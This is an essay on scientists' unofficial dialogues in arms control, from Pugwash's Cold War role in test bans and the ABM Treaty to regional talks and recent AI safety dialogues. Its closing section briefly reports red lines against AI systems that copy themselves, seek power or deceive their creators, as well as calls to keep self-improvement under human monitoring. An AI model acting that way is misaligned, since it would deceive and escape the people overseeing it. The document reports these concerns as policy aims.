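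Evangelista argues that scientists and other unofficial groups helped to produce the moratorium and Gorbachev's later proposals for disarmament. The title of historian Kai-Henrik Barth's study of these scientists, *Catalysts of Change* (2006), suggests a more modest role, in which they sped up changes that conditions already favored. That seems about right. The scientists probably influenced Gorbachev's aims less than his methods. They showed him how to answer SDI cheaply and how to prove that his test sites were inactive, and they gave him foreign witnesses.

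The joint measurements depended heavily on Velikhov's standing with Gorbachev. Velikhov's visits to secret sites made him enemies in the armed forces and the defence industry. Sagdeev recalls that in 1989 Gorbachev asked Velikhov to chair the new parliament's committee on the armed forces, but the defence industry insisted on its own candidate and Velikhov did not get the post.

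## Cases in which dialogue did and did not precede a change of policy

Historians have written mostly about dialogues that preceded a treaty or a surprising concession. Those cases are a biased sample, because scientists also met through long periods in which policy did not change. Even if Soviet delegates could reach their leaders before every success, that access explains very little unless they had less of it before the failures.

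### Three issues under three leaders

Evangelista made this kind of comparison in *Unarmed Forces*, which follows Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces (troops, tanks and other non-nuclear arms) under Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev. He described the design in an earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995). He wanted cases with and without foreign contacts, cases in which leaders did and did not have an opening to change policy, and both failures and successes.

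| Issue | Khrushchev | Brezhnev | Gorbachev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Partial ban in 1963, but no complete ban | Limit on the size of underground tests in 1974, but no complete ban | Moratorium from 1985 to 1987 |
| Conventional forces | Unilateral troop cuts | Large build-up, and talks on reductions that produced no treaty | Unilateral cuts announced in 1988 |
| Missile defence | Expansion of the Soviet programme | ABM Treaty of 1972 | Refusal to copy the American Strategic Defense Initiative |

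Dialogue did not always precede restraint. Khrushchev cut the army because he believed that nuclear weapons had made large ground forces obsolete, and this alienated much of the military, according to a report from the Wilson Center (1989). Pugwash was concentrating on nuclear weapons at the time, so he probably made the cuts without much help from foreign scientists. Dialogue on missile defence had little time to affect policy under Khrushchev. The Americans presented their case at Udaipur in January 1964, and his colleagues removed him that October.

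Gorbachev chose restraint on all three issues, which suggests that his general aims mattered more than any particular set of meetings. The nine cases therefore provide much less evidence than nine independent tests would.

### Why a closed state could be easier to move

In *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), Evangelista argues that outsiders have difficulty gaining access to a centralised state, but that its leader can act quickly once they have persuaded him. Outsiders can easily gain access to an open state, on his account, but have difficulty changing its policy. Political scientists in the 1970s had expected private contacts across borders to matter mainly in democracies and on subjects other than security. Evangelista points out that, by their reasoning, such contacts should have had almost no effect on Soviet security policy.

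Party records show that on 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat wrote privately from London to Alexander Topchiev, proposing a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disagreements in the test ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy and Yevgeny Fedorov asked the Central Committee to let a delegation attend. On 23 February, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter, the matter was on the agenda of the party's Secretariat, at the top of the Soviet system. American scientists, by contrast, could talk to a senator without permission, but no single senator had the power to stop nuclear tests.

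American scientists also had to compete with many other groups for attention, but Evangelista thinks respect for science gave Soviet scientists privileged access. The United States was not completely open, either. Evangelista and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the disarmament agency's advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

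The opening of the Soviet political system after 1989 tested the argument. Evangelista found that disarmament campaigners then became freer to promote their policies but less able to get the government to carry them out. Eduard Shevardnadze, the former foreign minister, wrote that people carried out directives from above only if common interests or "bonds of obedience and fear" connected them with the centre.

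This comparison stays within one country and includes many of the same people, which makes it more convincing than a contrast between Moscow and Washington. But the economy was also collapsing and the Soviet state soon broke up, so the change in political structure may not be the whole reason the campaigners became less effective.

### The same idea in three countries

In 1994 the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen compared countries instead of issues, asking why "common security" had such different effects in the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States. Common security was the idea that neither side could be safe unless the other felt safe too, and German Social Democrats did much to develop it. An international commission under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, adopted it in a 1982 report. The commission's Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, who became one of Gorbachev's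 advisers.

In February 1986, less than four years after the report, Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the superpowers could "only be mutual". West Germany took about ten years to accept common security. Its parties govern in coalitions and tend to look for consensus, so supporters had to win over the Social Democrats, then churches and trade unions, and eventually the conservatives. By the mid-1980s Chancellor Helmut Kohl was using similar language, and his government welcomed Gorbachev's proposals earlier than its allies did. In the United States, supporters of common security could easily reach members of Congress, but they never won a majority for it.

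Risse-Kappen's explanation, like Evangelista's, rests on political structure. In Moscow an idea had to suit one leader, in Bonn it had to suit several parties, and in Washington it needed a new coalition for almost every vote. But the Soviet political structure was the same in 1982 and 1986, so the change of leader, not the structure, explains why the Soviet government listened only in the later year.

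Risse-Kappen wrote that exchanges between Western and Soviet experts had almost no effect on Soviet policy before Gorbachev, but Evangelista gives Soviet scientists a good deal of credit for the ABM Treaty, signed under Brezhnev. If Evangelista is even partly right, dialogue can influence policy without a reformer in power, as long as the leader wants an agreement.

### Failures under Brezhnev

The failure to agree on a complete test ban is evidence against the view that scientists help mainly by solving technical problems. Seismologists had become much better at identifying underground tests by the late 1960s, yet the treaty of 1974 still allowed explosions of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated on a complete ban from 1977 to 1980, and Moscow agreed in principle to tamper-proof seismic stations on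 its territory, similar to the "black boxes" of 1962. But the American weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, relations worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and President Reagan chose not to resume the talks.

The failure to limit multiple warheads is a better comparison with the ABM Treaty because it happened in the same negotiations and involved many of the same scientists. A missile with several accurate warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives both sides a reason to strike first. American and Soviet scientists had already discussed this danger at the SADS meeting of December 1967.

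When the SALT negotiators discussed banning multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) in 1970, each government made a proposal that the other was almost certain to refuse. The United States wanted a ban that included inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but not testing, which would have let it catch up with the Americans, who had already tested theirs. The United States began deploying MIRVs that June, and SALT I did not limit them.

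American scientists had access to Henry Kissinger, who was running Nixon's policy by 1969. Around 1960 he had attended an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT with Paul Doty and Jerome Wiesner. In 1974 he said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of multiple warheads at the time. The scientists had met repeatedly, but the United States was ahead in multiple warheads and its government did not want to give up the lead. By contrast, Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ABM system.

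Talks on reducing conventional forces in central Europe opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in early 1989 without a treaty. The two alliances could not agree on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had. NATO made a new proposal in December 1985. When the talks resumed early in 1986, the Soviet response was cautious and critical but moderate enough to raise hopes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *West Proposes Military Pullback for Central Europe*. Some people in the West were not eager for a treaty either. *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe*, a study by Bowman, an American air force officer, concluded that a treaty based on the positions the two sides then held would not improve NATO's readiness.

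Scientists had discussed conventional forces much less than nuclear weapons. Pugwash closed its study group on European security in 1968 and did not start a working group on conventional forces until 1984. The deadlock in Vienna may therefore be a case of failure without much dialogue, unlike the other two failures, which happened despite it.

### How German ideas about defence reached Moscow

Pugwash's new working group discussed non-offensive defence, the idea that an army can be strong enough to stop an invasion but lack the means to launch one. Such an army would have fewer massed tanks and more dispersed defenders. West European peace researchers developed several versions of the idea. *Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) traces one from the Bonn home of Lutz Unterseher, an independent West German analyst, to Gorbachev's advisers.

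In January 1987 an attaché at the Soviet embassy invited Unterseher to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers on restructuring armies. Unterseher correctly suspected that the man worked for the KGB. He handed the papers over anyway, because he used only open sources and wanted analysts in Moscow to read his work. He recounts this in *Pleasant Lunches* (2018).

One likely reader was Andrei Kokoshin, the military analyst who had helped plan the Soviet response to SDI. He belonged to the Pugwash working group. Evangelista, who interviewed him in November 1990, wrote that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced him. In 1988 Kokoshin and Major General Valentin Larionov published an article on conventional forces, with a note describing West European specialists who wanted NATO to make unilateral cuts in the hope that the Warsaw Pact would respond.

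Gorbachev made the first move on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would withdraw 50,000 troops from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, including six tank divisions and units trained for assault river crossings. He would reorganise the remaining forces for defence. A believer in non-offensive defence would have started with these changes.

Other Western proposals were reaching Moscow. That September, American and Soviet specialists had met there to discuss conventional forces, as Conetta (1989) recorded in *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reductions in Europe*. Jonathan Dean, a former American negotiator in Vienna, proposed that both sides halve their troops and offensive weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals over ten years, according to Defense & Disarmament Alternatives (1989). Gorbachev's plan was smaller and unilateral, so it was closer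 to Unterseher's approach.

The evidence is good up to Kokoshin but weak beyond him. Knight, a friend of Unterseher's, acknowledges that he does not know who in Moscow requested the papers and has no clear evidence that Kokoshin briefed Gorbachev. On 31 October 1988 Gorbachev met advisers to plan the speech. The notes list five advisers, but not Kokoshin or his superior, Arbatov.

Kokoshin and Larionov also revived the work of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet general who had argued for defensive strategies in the 1920s. Knight sees this as a shrewd way to make German ideas acceptable to Soviet officers. But Svechin may also have influenced Kokoshin and Larionov themselves, in which case they relied less on Unterseher's ideas.

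Gorbachev already wanted to cut military spending before he heard of non-offensive defence. Snyder (1988) argued at the time that Gorbachev and his allies promoted strategic ideas that helped their domestic programme. Unterseher and other advocates of non-offensive defence probably had more influence on which units Gorbachev withdrew than on his decision to withdraw any.

### What broader studies have found

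Nobody has a large, reliable set of cases to compare. Stephen Clare, who reviewed Track II dialogue for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found one statistical analysis that associated it with a higher chance of an "effective outcome" in negotiations. He gave this little weight because the study was not an experiment, no further analyses supported it, and it may not have measured the right thing.

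Even a much larger study would be prone to selection bias, because governments tend to permit dialogue when relations are already improving. Suppose that relations are improving in 50 disputes and worsening in another 50. Scientists meet in 40 of the improving disputes and 10 of the worsening ones. Governments reach agreement in half of the improving disputes and a tenth of the worsening ones, whether or not scientists meet. A researcher would find 21 agreements in the 50 disputes with dialogue and 9 in the 50 without it. Dialogue would seem to more than double the chance of agreement, although it had no effect in this example.

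Selection can also make dialogue look worse than it is, for example if donors pay for meetings mainly in the most hopeless conflicts.

In other cases, a change of policy may lead to the dialogue. Risse-Kappen reports that Soviet civilian experts were at first quite hostile to non-offensive defence and became more sympathetic in print only after Gorbachev took power. Some may have been free to say what they thought, and others may have been following Gorbachev. A statistical study that counted contacts and later policy changes could not distinguish these two explanations.

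What interviewees say about their influence depends on what they count as success. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) draws on more than 40 interviews with campaigners, researchers and funders. Those connected with the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons often cited its existence as proof of their influence, though no country has disarmed because of it. Many American and West European specialists wanted limits on actual arsenals and were disappointed. Onderco leaned towards "not really" on whether civil society groups had directly reduced the risk of nuclear use, but found that they had built networks and brought new people and ideas into the debate.

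John Halstead, also writing for Founders Pledge, argues that a few big successes account for much of the value of policy work. A donor who accepts this still needs to know how rare such successes are.

### What the successes had in common

Soviet participants had access to their leaders in all the stronger cases, and most had met the same foreigners many times. But Soviet scientists also had both advantages in the years when governments failed to limit multiple warheads or agree on a complete test ban. Access and repeated contact were clearly not enough to change policy, though they may have been necessary.

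Dialogue was more likely to precede a change of policy when a leader already wanted an agreement, or at least a cheaper defence policy. Brezhnev wanted a treaty when the scientists argued against ABMs, and Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending when Kokoshin was reading German papers on defence. The American government had to want the agreement too, as the failure to limit multiple warheads shows. Evangelista notes that quarrels over Vietnam, Czechoslovakia, Afghanistan and human rights could still hinder agreement.

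This pattern rests on perhaps four successes, all in one country and most under one leader. Historians also judge what a leader wanted partly from what he later did, which makes the pattern look neater than it was. A leader who already wants an agreement is also the one most likely to reach it without scientists' help.

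## Pugwash after the Cold War and the evidence for its regional dialogues

Pugwash received its greatest public recognition after the Cold War ended. On 13 October 1995 the Norwegian Nobel Committee split that year's Peace Prize equally between Joseph Rotblat and Pugwash. The committee's *Press release* (1995) praised "their efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". Because the prize recognised efforts, the committee did not have to judge how well they had worked.

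### The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize came fifty years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and forty years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. France had resumed nuclear testing in the South Pacific that September, and China was testing too. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* reported that Francis Sejersted, the Nobel committee's chairman, condemned both countries and told reporters that one reason for the prize was "a sort of protest against testing of nuclear weapons". *A reminder of responsibility* (1995), an editorial in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, also linked the award to the French and Chinese tests, and did not describe it as a celebration of any great triumph.

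In his *Award ceremony speech* that December, Sejersted said cautiously that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in the processes that led to the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT I and the Biological Weapons Convention. He did not mention the 1987 missile treaty or the Chemical Weapons Convention, both on Pugwash's own list. Others have been less careful. A short summary on the Nobel Prize website credits Pugwash members with "a key role behind the scenes" in drafting the test ban and non-proliferation treaties. The Los Angeles Times reported that a joint proposal on seismic monitoring had helped the negotiations to ban some tests, although the proposal was about underground tests, which the 1963 treaty did not cover.

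The prize is weak evidence of influence. Sejersted cited no document or decision that Pugwash had changed. In an anniversary year, with nuclear tests in the Pacific, the committee might well have chosen the best-known group of anti-nuclear scientists even if it thought their effect on treaties was small.

John Holdren, an American physicist who chaired Pugwash's executive committee, gave the organisation's Nobel lecture, *Arms Limitation and Peace Building in the Post-Cold-War World*. He called the prize more an encouragement than a reward. He thought that hawks who credited deterrence for the world's survival and doves who credited dialogue and treaties were probably both underestimating luck. He still believed that Pugwash's participants had "contributed measurably" to a safer world, but he did not explain how their contribution had been measured.

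### A less unusual meeting place

By 1995 American and Russian scientists no longer needed Pugwash to meet each other. American and Russian inspectors were visiting each other's missile bases, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories were working together to secure plutonium and uranium. In its own history on the Nobel Prize website, Pugwash acknowledges "a much wider array of unofficial channels". As early as 1987, Barnaby, who had run Pugwash's office in the late 1960s, wrote in *The Pugwash Conference Turns 30* that most international institutions do their job well for ten to fifteen years and then linger on, and that Pugwash was already fading.

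Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, writes that Russians who took part after the Soviet Union broke up were also less able to influence their new government, which was preoccupied with economic and ethnic troubles. Spencer is a long-standing member of the Canadian group and sympathetic to Pugwash, but she says that, apart from the ABM Treaty, she knows of no independent proof for most of the influence that Mikhail Millionshchikov claimed in 1972.

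Pugwash responded partly by giving more attention to abolishing nuclear weapons. In his lecture Holdren called for a treaty against using them first, and for countries to ensure that any launch would take hours or days, for example by storing warheads apart from missiles. He would accept nuclear deterrence only provisionally. In the 1960s American and Soviet delegates had taken deterrence as their starting point, and many Japanese participants had objected. By 2025 the leadership had moved much closer to the Japanese view. Pugwash's *Hiroshima Declaration 2025* (2025) holds that policies of nuclear deterrence "offer no real security". This position is more faithful to the founders' aims, but it probably makes Pugwash less useful to officials who want advice on managing the weapons they have.

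The participants changed as well. At the 2025 conference, the speakers in the sessions on Europe, the Middle East and north-east Asia were politicians, diplomats, retired officers and policy analysts. Natural scientists spoke mainly about the effects of nuclear war and the role of scientists. This is understandable, because physicists could work through calculations about missiles and interceptors together, but territorial disputes involve no equivalent calculation. In this respect, Pugwash's later work resembles the Vietnam contact of 1967, in which the intermediaries needed the right acquaintances more than technical knowledge.

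### Cotta-Ramusino and the evidence

In 2002 the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino became secretary general of Pugwash and shifted its focus to conflicts in which one side had nuclear weapons or might want them. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Dialogue Across Divides*, give the fullest account of this work. They report that many of the "old guard" objected because arms control between East and West seemed to have dropped off the agenda. The organisation was small for such an ambitious programme, with four offices and three full-time staff in 2003.

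Christiansen is now Pugwash's programme director and Simonen sits on its council. They wrote the book to preserve the knowledge of ageing participants, interviewing as many as they could. Their short history of the Cold War treaties follows Pugwash's own text almost word for word. Still, they describe Pugwash's impact on world politics as "modest", which suggests the book is not simply promotional. They also describe the difficulty of documenting Cotta-Ramusino's work, which future historians will share. He did much of it by staying in constant touch with key people by phone, and phone calls leave much less of a record than the reports Soviet delegates had to write.

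### India, Pakistan and Kashmir

India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir and have each controlled part of it since their first war over it, in 1947–48. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Pugwash had difficulty meeting in the region. It had to postpone a conference in the Indian city of Agra from November 2001 to March 2002, mainly because some participants had trouble getting visas and air travel was disrupted.

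In December 2004 Pugwash brought Kashmiris from both sides of the dividing line together with Indians and Pakistanis in Kathmandu, Nepal. Such meetings were extremely rare. Pugwash held another in Islamabad in March 2006. During that visit Omar Abdullah, a leading politician from the Indian side, met the Pakistani president, Pervez Musharraf. The participants could not commit their governments to anything.

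Four months after the Kathmandu meeting, a bus service began to carry passengers across the Line of Control for the first time in more than half a century. India had proposed the bus before the meeting, in October 2003. India and Pakistan had also begun a ceasefire along the line that November, and their leaders had agreed in January 2004 to resume talks. Pugwash was therefore working while relations were already improving, when a dialogue is most likely to look successful whether or not it has any effect.

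India and Pakistan also had a secret channel, so they did not need Pugwash to carry messages. Through it, envoys of Musharraf and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, discussed a settlement that would leave the Line of Control in place but make it matter less. The Pugwash meetings may have been more useful to the Kashmiris, whom both governments mostly kept out of the negotiations. The secret talks stalled as Musharraf lost power, and the attack on Mumbai by Pakistani gunmen in November 2008 ended hopes of reviving them soon. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025.

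### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran says it enriches uranium for peaceful purposes, but the same process can make material for bombs. Pugwash held meetings in Iran and brought Iranians together with Americans elsewhere, when their governments had no diplomatic relations. William Perry, a former American defence secretary, took part in some of these talks in 2008.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit enrichment and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The best-documented route to that agreement was through official talks, which American and Iranian diplomats began secretly in Oman in 2012 with help from the Omani government. Scientists mattered in the final months, but as government officials. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, settled many of the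 technical details. Both had been at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s.

Earlier unofficial meetings could have shown each side which limits the other might accept. But several other groups were talking to Iranians in the same years, and participants' memories of useful conversations are not enough to distinguish Pugwash's effect from theirs.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons. In November 2025 the Pugwash (2025) council still thought a deal was achievable in which Iran would give up that uranium under international oversight and restore full cooperation with inspectors, while the Americans and Europeans lifted sanctions in step. On 27 February 2026 Pugwash appealed to the American and Iranian presidents for diplomacy. On 5 March, according to Pugwash's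 list of statements, its leaders issued a statement on the American and Israeli attack on Iran.

### A Middle East zone

In a weapons-free zone, every country in a region gives up certain weapons and lets others verify that it has done so. At a conference in 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, later became president of Pugwash.

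The main obstacle is that Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its nuclear weapons, wants regional peace before disarmament, while Egypt and other Arab states want to deal with the weapons first. Governments planned a conference on the zone for Helsinki in 2012, but it did not take place. Israeli and Arab officials met informally in Switzerland in 2013 and 2014 but did not agree on an agenda. When the United Nations began holding annual conferences on the zone in 2019, Israel did not attend.

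Pugwash could give Israelis, Arabs and Iranians a place to hear one another's reasons, but their governments already knew what they disagreed about. The 2025 Hiroshima conference shows the extent and limits of this contact. The programme (Pugwash, 2025) lists Itamar Yaar, a former deputy national security adviser of Israel, and Saeed Khatibzadeh, a serving Iranian deputy foreign minister. They spoke in consecutive sessions on their countries' views of the region, each as the only speaker.

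No zone exists, so no one can be credited with creating one. Pugwash's *Regional Security* lists a continuing project on the subject, with the broader and more cautious aim of a dialogue on non-proliferation and security in the Middle East.

### The Korean peninsula

Cotta-Ramusino turned Pugwash's attention to three regions, including North-east Asia, but Christiansen and Simonen concentrate on the Middle East and South Asia, where he did most of his work. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and its sixth in 2017. Official negotiations among six countries broke down in 2009, and President Trump's meetings with Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019 produced no lasting limits.

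The Hiroshima session on the region had speakers from Japanese, South Korean and American institutions, but none from North Korea. The council's statement called for the main countries to engage in a "more creatively-framed risk reduction dialogue" without explaining what that would involve. Of all the regional efforts, this one offers the least evidence to test. Soviet physicists could attend Pugwash because their leaders had approved, and they could report back to those leaders. A discussion among North Korea's neighbours may improve their own policies, but it gives them no such way to reach the leadership in Pyongyang.

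### The Taliban in Qatar

Pugwash held a meeting near Doha, Qatar, on 2 and 3 May 2015. Representatives of the Taliban, which was then fighting the Afghan government, met Afghan politicians and people close to the government, including an uncle of President Ashraf Ghani. Everyone attended in a private capacity, and both sides denied that they were negotiating. News agencies reported the meeting at the time, so Pugwash is not the only source for it.

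According to the statement Pugwash issued afterwards, the participants agreed that foreign forces should leave Afghanistan soon, though some wanted Afghans to reach a political settlement first. They also supported a recognised Taliban office in Doha. They did not agree on a ceasefire.

Two months later, Taliban and government representatives held official talks in Murree, Pakistan. This is the closest any of the regional dialogues came to an immediate result. But Pakistan arranged the talks and had its own means of pressuring the Taliban. A second round collapsed at the end of July, when news broke that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, had died two years before.

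Pugwash was one of several channels to the Taliban. American officials had begun meeting Taliban representatives secretly in 2010, and a French research institute had brought Taliban and Afghan politicians together near Paris in December 2012. In February 2020, the United States agreed with the Taliban in Doha to withdraw its troops. The withdrawal of foreign forces had been the Taliban's main demand throughout the war, so its appearance in the 2015 statement does not show that the idea came from the meeting. The Afghan government was not a party to the 2020 agreement, and the Taliban overthrew it in August 2021.

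The meeting showed that people on both sides were willing to sit together and publish an account of their discussions. Probably nothing stronger can be claimed for it. It may have made the talks in Murree slightly easier, but those talks followed so soon, and under so much Pakistani pressure, that the size of any effect is unclear.

### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Pugwash a reason to return to its original subject. Pugwash kept its ties with Russian colleagues, as its recent meetings show.

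| Date | Meeting | Russian involvement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Leaders' visit to Moscow and St Petersburg | The Russian Pugwash Committee and Academy of Sciences invited them |
| November 2025 | Conference in Hiroshima | Three Russians spoke in the main sessions |
| December 2025 | Workshop on Nordic security in Uppsala, Sweden | No Russians among the sixteen participants |
| March 2026 | Conference on non-proliferation in Moscow | A Russian research centre organised it, and Pugwash's secretary general spoke |
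| October 2026 | Online seminar on northern Europe | Russian experts took part |

The October 2025 visit is the best evidence that the Russian group still has access to officials. Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* reports meetings with Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov and the president of the Academy, but does not describe what they said. The Russian state presumably had its own reasons to welcome respectable foreigners during the war, as the Soviet state did in 1960.

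Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, is now secretary general. In her Moscow speech (Pugwash, 2026), she asked the United States and Russia to keep to the limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired. Vladimir Putin had already proposed this, and President Trump had at first welcomed the idea. Hallberg mentioned military confrontations involving nuclear powers but did not name Ukraine, perhaps out of tact or because speaking in Moscow required it. The council had been more direct the previous November, when it wrote that the war in Ukraine had revived "nuclear coercion as a tool of statecraft".

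Pugwash has more difficulty finding an audience in Western Europe. In July 2026 twelve people met in Yerevan, the Armenian capital, to plan a project on European security after the war. Christiansen and Christoph report in *Yerevan workshop on the future of European security* that most European governments could not politically contemplate new arms control or dialogue with Russia under current conditions. The group also accepted that a private organisation could do very little to end the war. Pugwash did not name the participants, but the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* confirms that the association's chairman, the former American official Thomas Countryman, went to Armenia for the dialogue.

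The Yerevan discussion was most useful on what might be possible before a political settlement. Participants considered a study of past agreements. It found that all ten measures to reduce the risk of accidental conflict were still in force, while agreements that limited forces had survived less often. Hotlines, rules for avoiding collisions at sea and warnings of missile launches help both sides immediately and require little trust. Some participants also wanted to revisit Pugwash's 1980s work on non-offensive defence.

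### Hiroshima and the new work on AI

The latest general conference, the 63rd, met in Hiroshima from 1 to 5 November 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported about 190 participants from around 40 countries and regions, while Hiroshima Prefecture counted about 150 invited participants from 38 countries. The 36 students and young professionals who joined may explain most of the difference.

Pugwash's president, Hussain Al-Shahristani, is an Iraqi nuclear scientist whom Saddam Hussein imprisoned after he refused to work on a bomb. He later served as Iraq's oil minister and deputy prime minister, so he has the scientific background of Pugwash's older kind of participant and the political experience of the newer kind.

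*Report of Working Group 5* (Alic and Street, 2025) records that a Swede and an American convened the working group on European security. In 1964, a Soviet scientist, a Swede and an American had together convened a Pugwash working group on arms limitation. The change is small, but it fits a period in which Russians take part more easily as speakers and guests than as joint organisers.

Artificial intelligence has become a regular subject. On 13 July 2026 twenty specialists in computing, physics, law, international politics and industry met for a day in Rome. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* reports their view that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough if an AI system has already selected the information, framed the choices and used up the time to think. They wanted decision-makers to have independent assessments and enough time to reject a machine's advice. They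 also thought AI could help verify treaties, for instance by analysing satellite images, but that better surveillance might expose hidden missiles and so make a first strike more tempting.

The participants doubted that governments could copy nuclear treaties directly, because private companies develop much of the technology and it has many uses. They preferred separate rules for particular dangers, such as an agreement that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Over the next three days, Pugwash helped organise a larger meeting at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes this meeting, which brought together Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and people from AI companies. By December, Pugwash's website also listed a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risks and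 disruptive technologies. The Rome group recommended that future work produce practical proposals for verification and transparency rather than more broad studies of AI and nuclear command.

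## Scientists' dialogues on AI safety compared with the Cold War record

Pugwash came late to AI. By the time of its Rome workshop in July 2026, another group of Chinese and Western scientists had met five times to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Scholars and former officials from the United States and China had been talking privately for years, and the two governments had agreed to start their own dialogue. Supporters of these meetings often cite the Cold War as a precedent. Some of the conditions that helped Soviet and American scientists exist today, but there is still little that both sides can measure.

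### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Participants publish a statement after each meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the first four statements, and Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026) prints the fifth in full.

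| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" for AI development, and international cooperation |
| Venice, September 2024 | Treatment of AI safety as a global public good, with emergency plans and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Cooperation against misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend |
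| London, April 2026 | Protection against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

The Beijing red lines were limits that no developer should cross. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes them as ruling out systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice the scientists turned to verification and wanted developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that a system would stay within the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls on states to support independent research on verification.

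The London meeting, at the Royal Society, focused more narrowly on cyberattacks using AI. The participants predicted that within a year people "with minimal capacity" would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability at which a company must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay the release. A "legal compact" would set these levels, because the participants did not want to rely on voluntary promises alone. They also wanted the leading AI countries to share information about attacks, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

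The English and Chinese texts of the London statement differ slightly on an important point. The scientists recommend in English that states "commit to prevention efforts", but in the official Chinese translation that states commit to working together on prevention. A reader in Washington could accept the English wording without accepting the Chinese. Smaller differences in the wording of the 1967 bombing offer to Hanoi caused trouble.

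The Beijing red lines would have restricted what the leading companies could build, while the London statement was mostly about keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals. The two governments already share that aim. A speaker in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* said both clearly worry about malicious use by non-state actors. The scientists may have chosen the subject for this reason, much as the Pugwash participants of 1958 put a test ban first because they thought it would be the easiest agreement to check.

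### Research priorities in Singapore and principles in Rome

The government of Singapore brought scientists together in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area: making society better able to withstand misuse and failures.

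More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and people from government safety institutes. Like Pugwash participants, they contributed as individuals. They describe the document as a scientific consensus, not a policy, and argue that countries can often share research on risks "at little to no competitive cost". This probably made agreement much easier, but a company can endorse a list of research topics without changing what it releases.

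The Nobel laureates who met near Rome in July 2026 asked for much more. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counted more than 200 participants, including specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Over a dozen laureates signed the declaration on 16 July, according to Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*. The text, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), ends with the best-known line of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and its main requests on AI are these:

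- a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems
- no launch of a nuclear weapon on the final decision of an automated system
- no fully automated self-improvement of AI systems unless people can monitor and halt it
- shared means of verification, so that countries and companies can slow down together.

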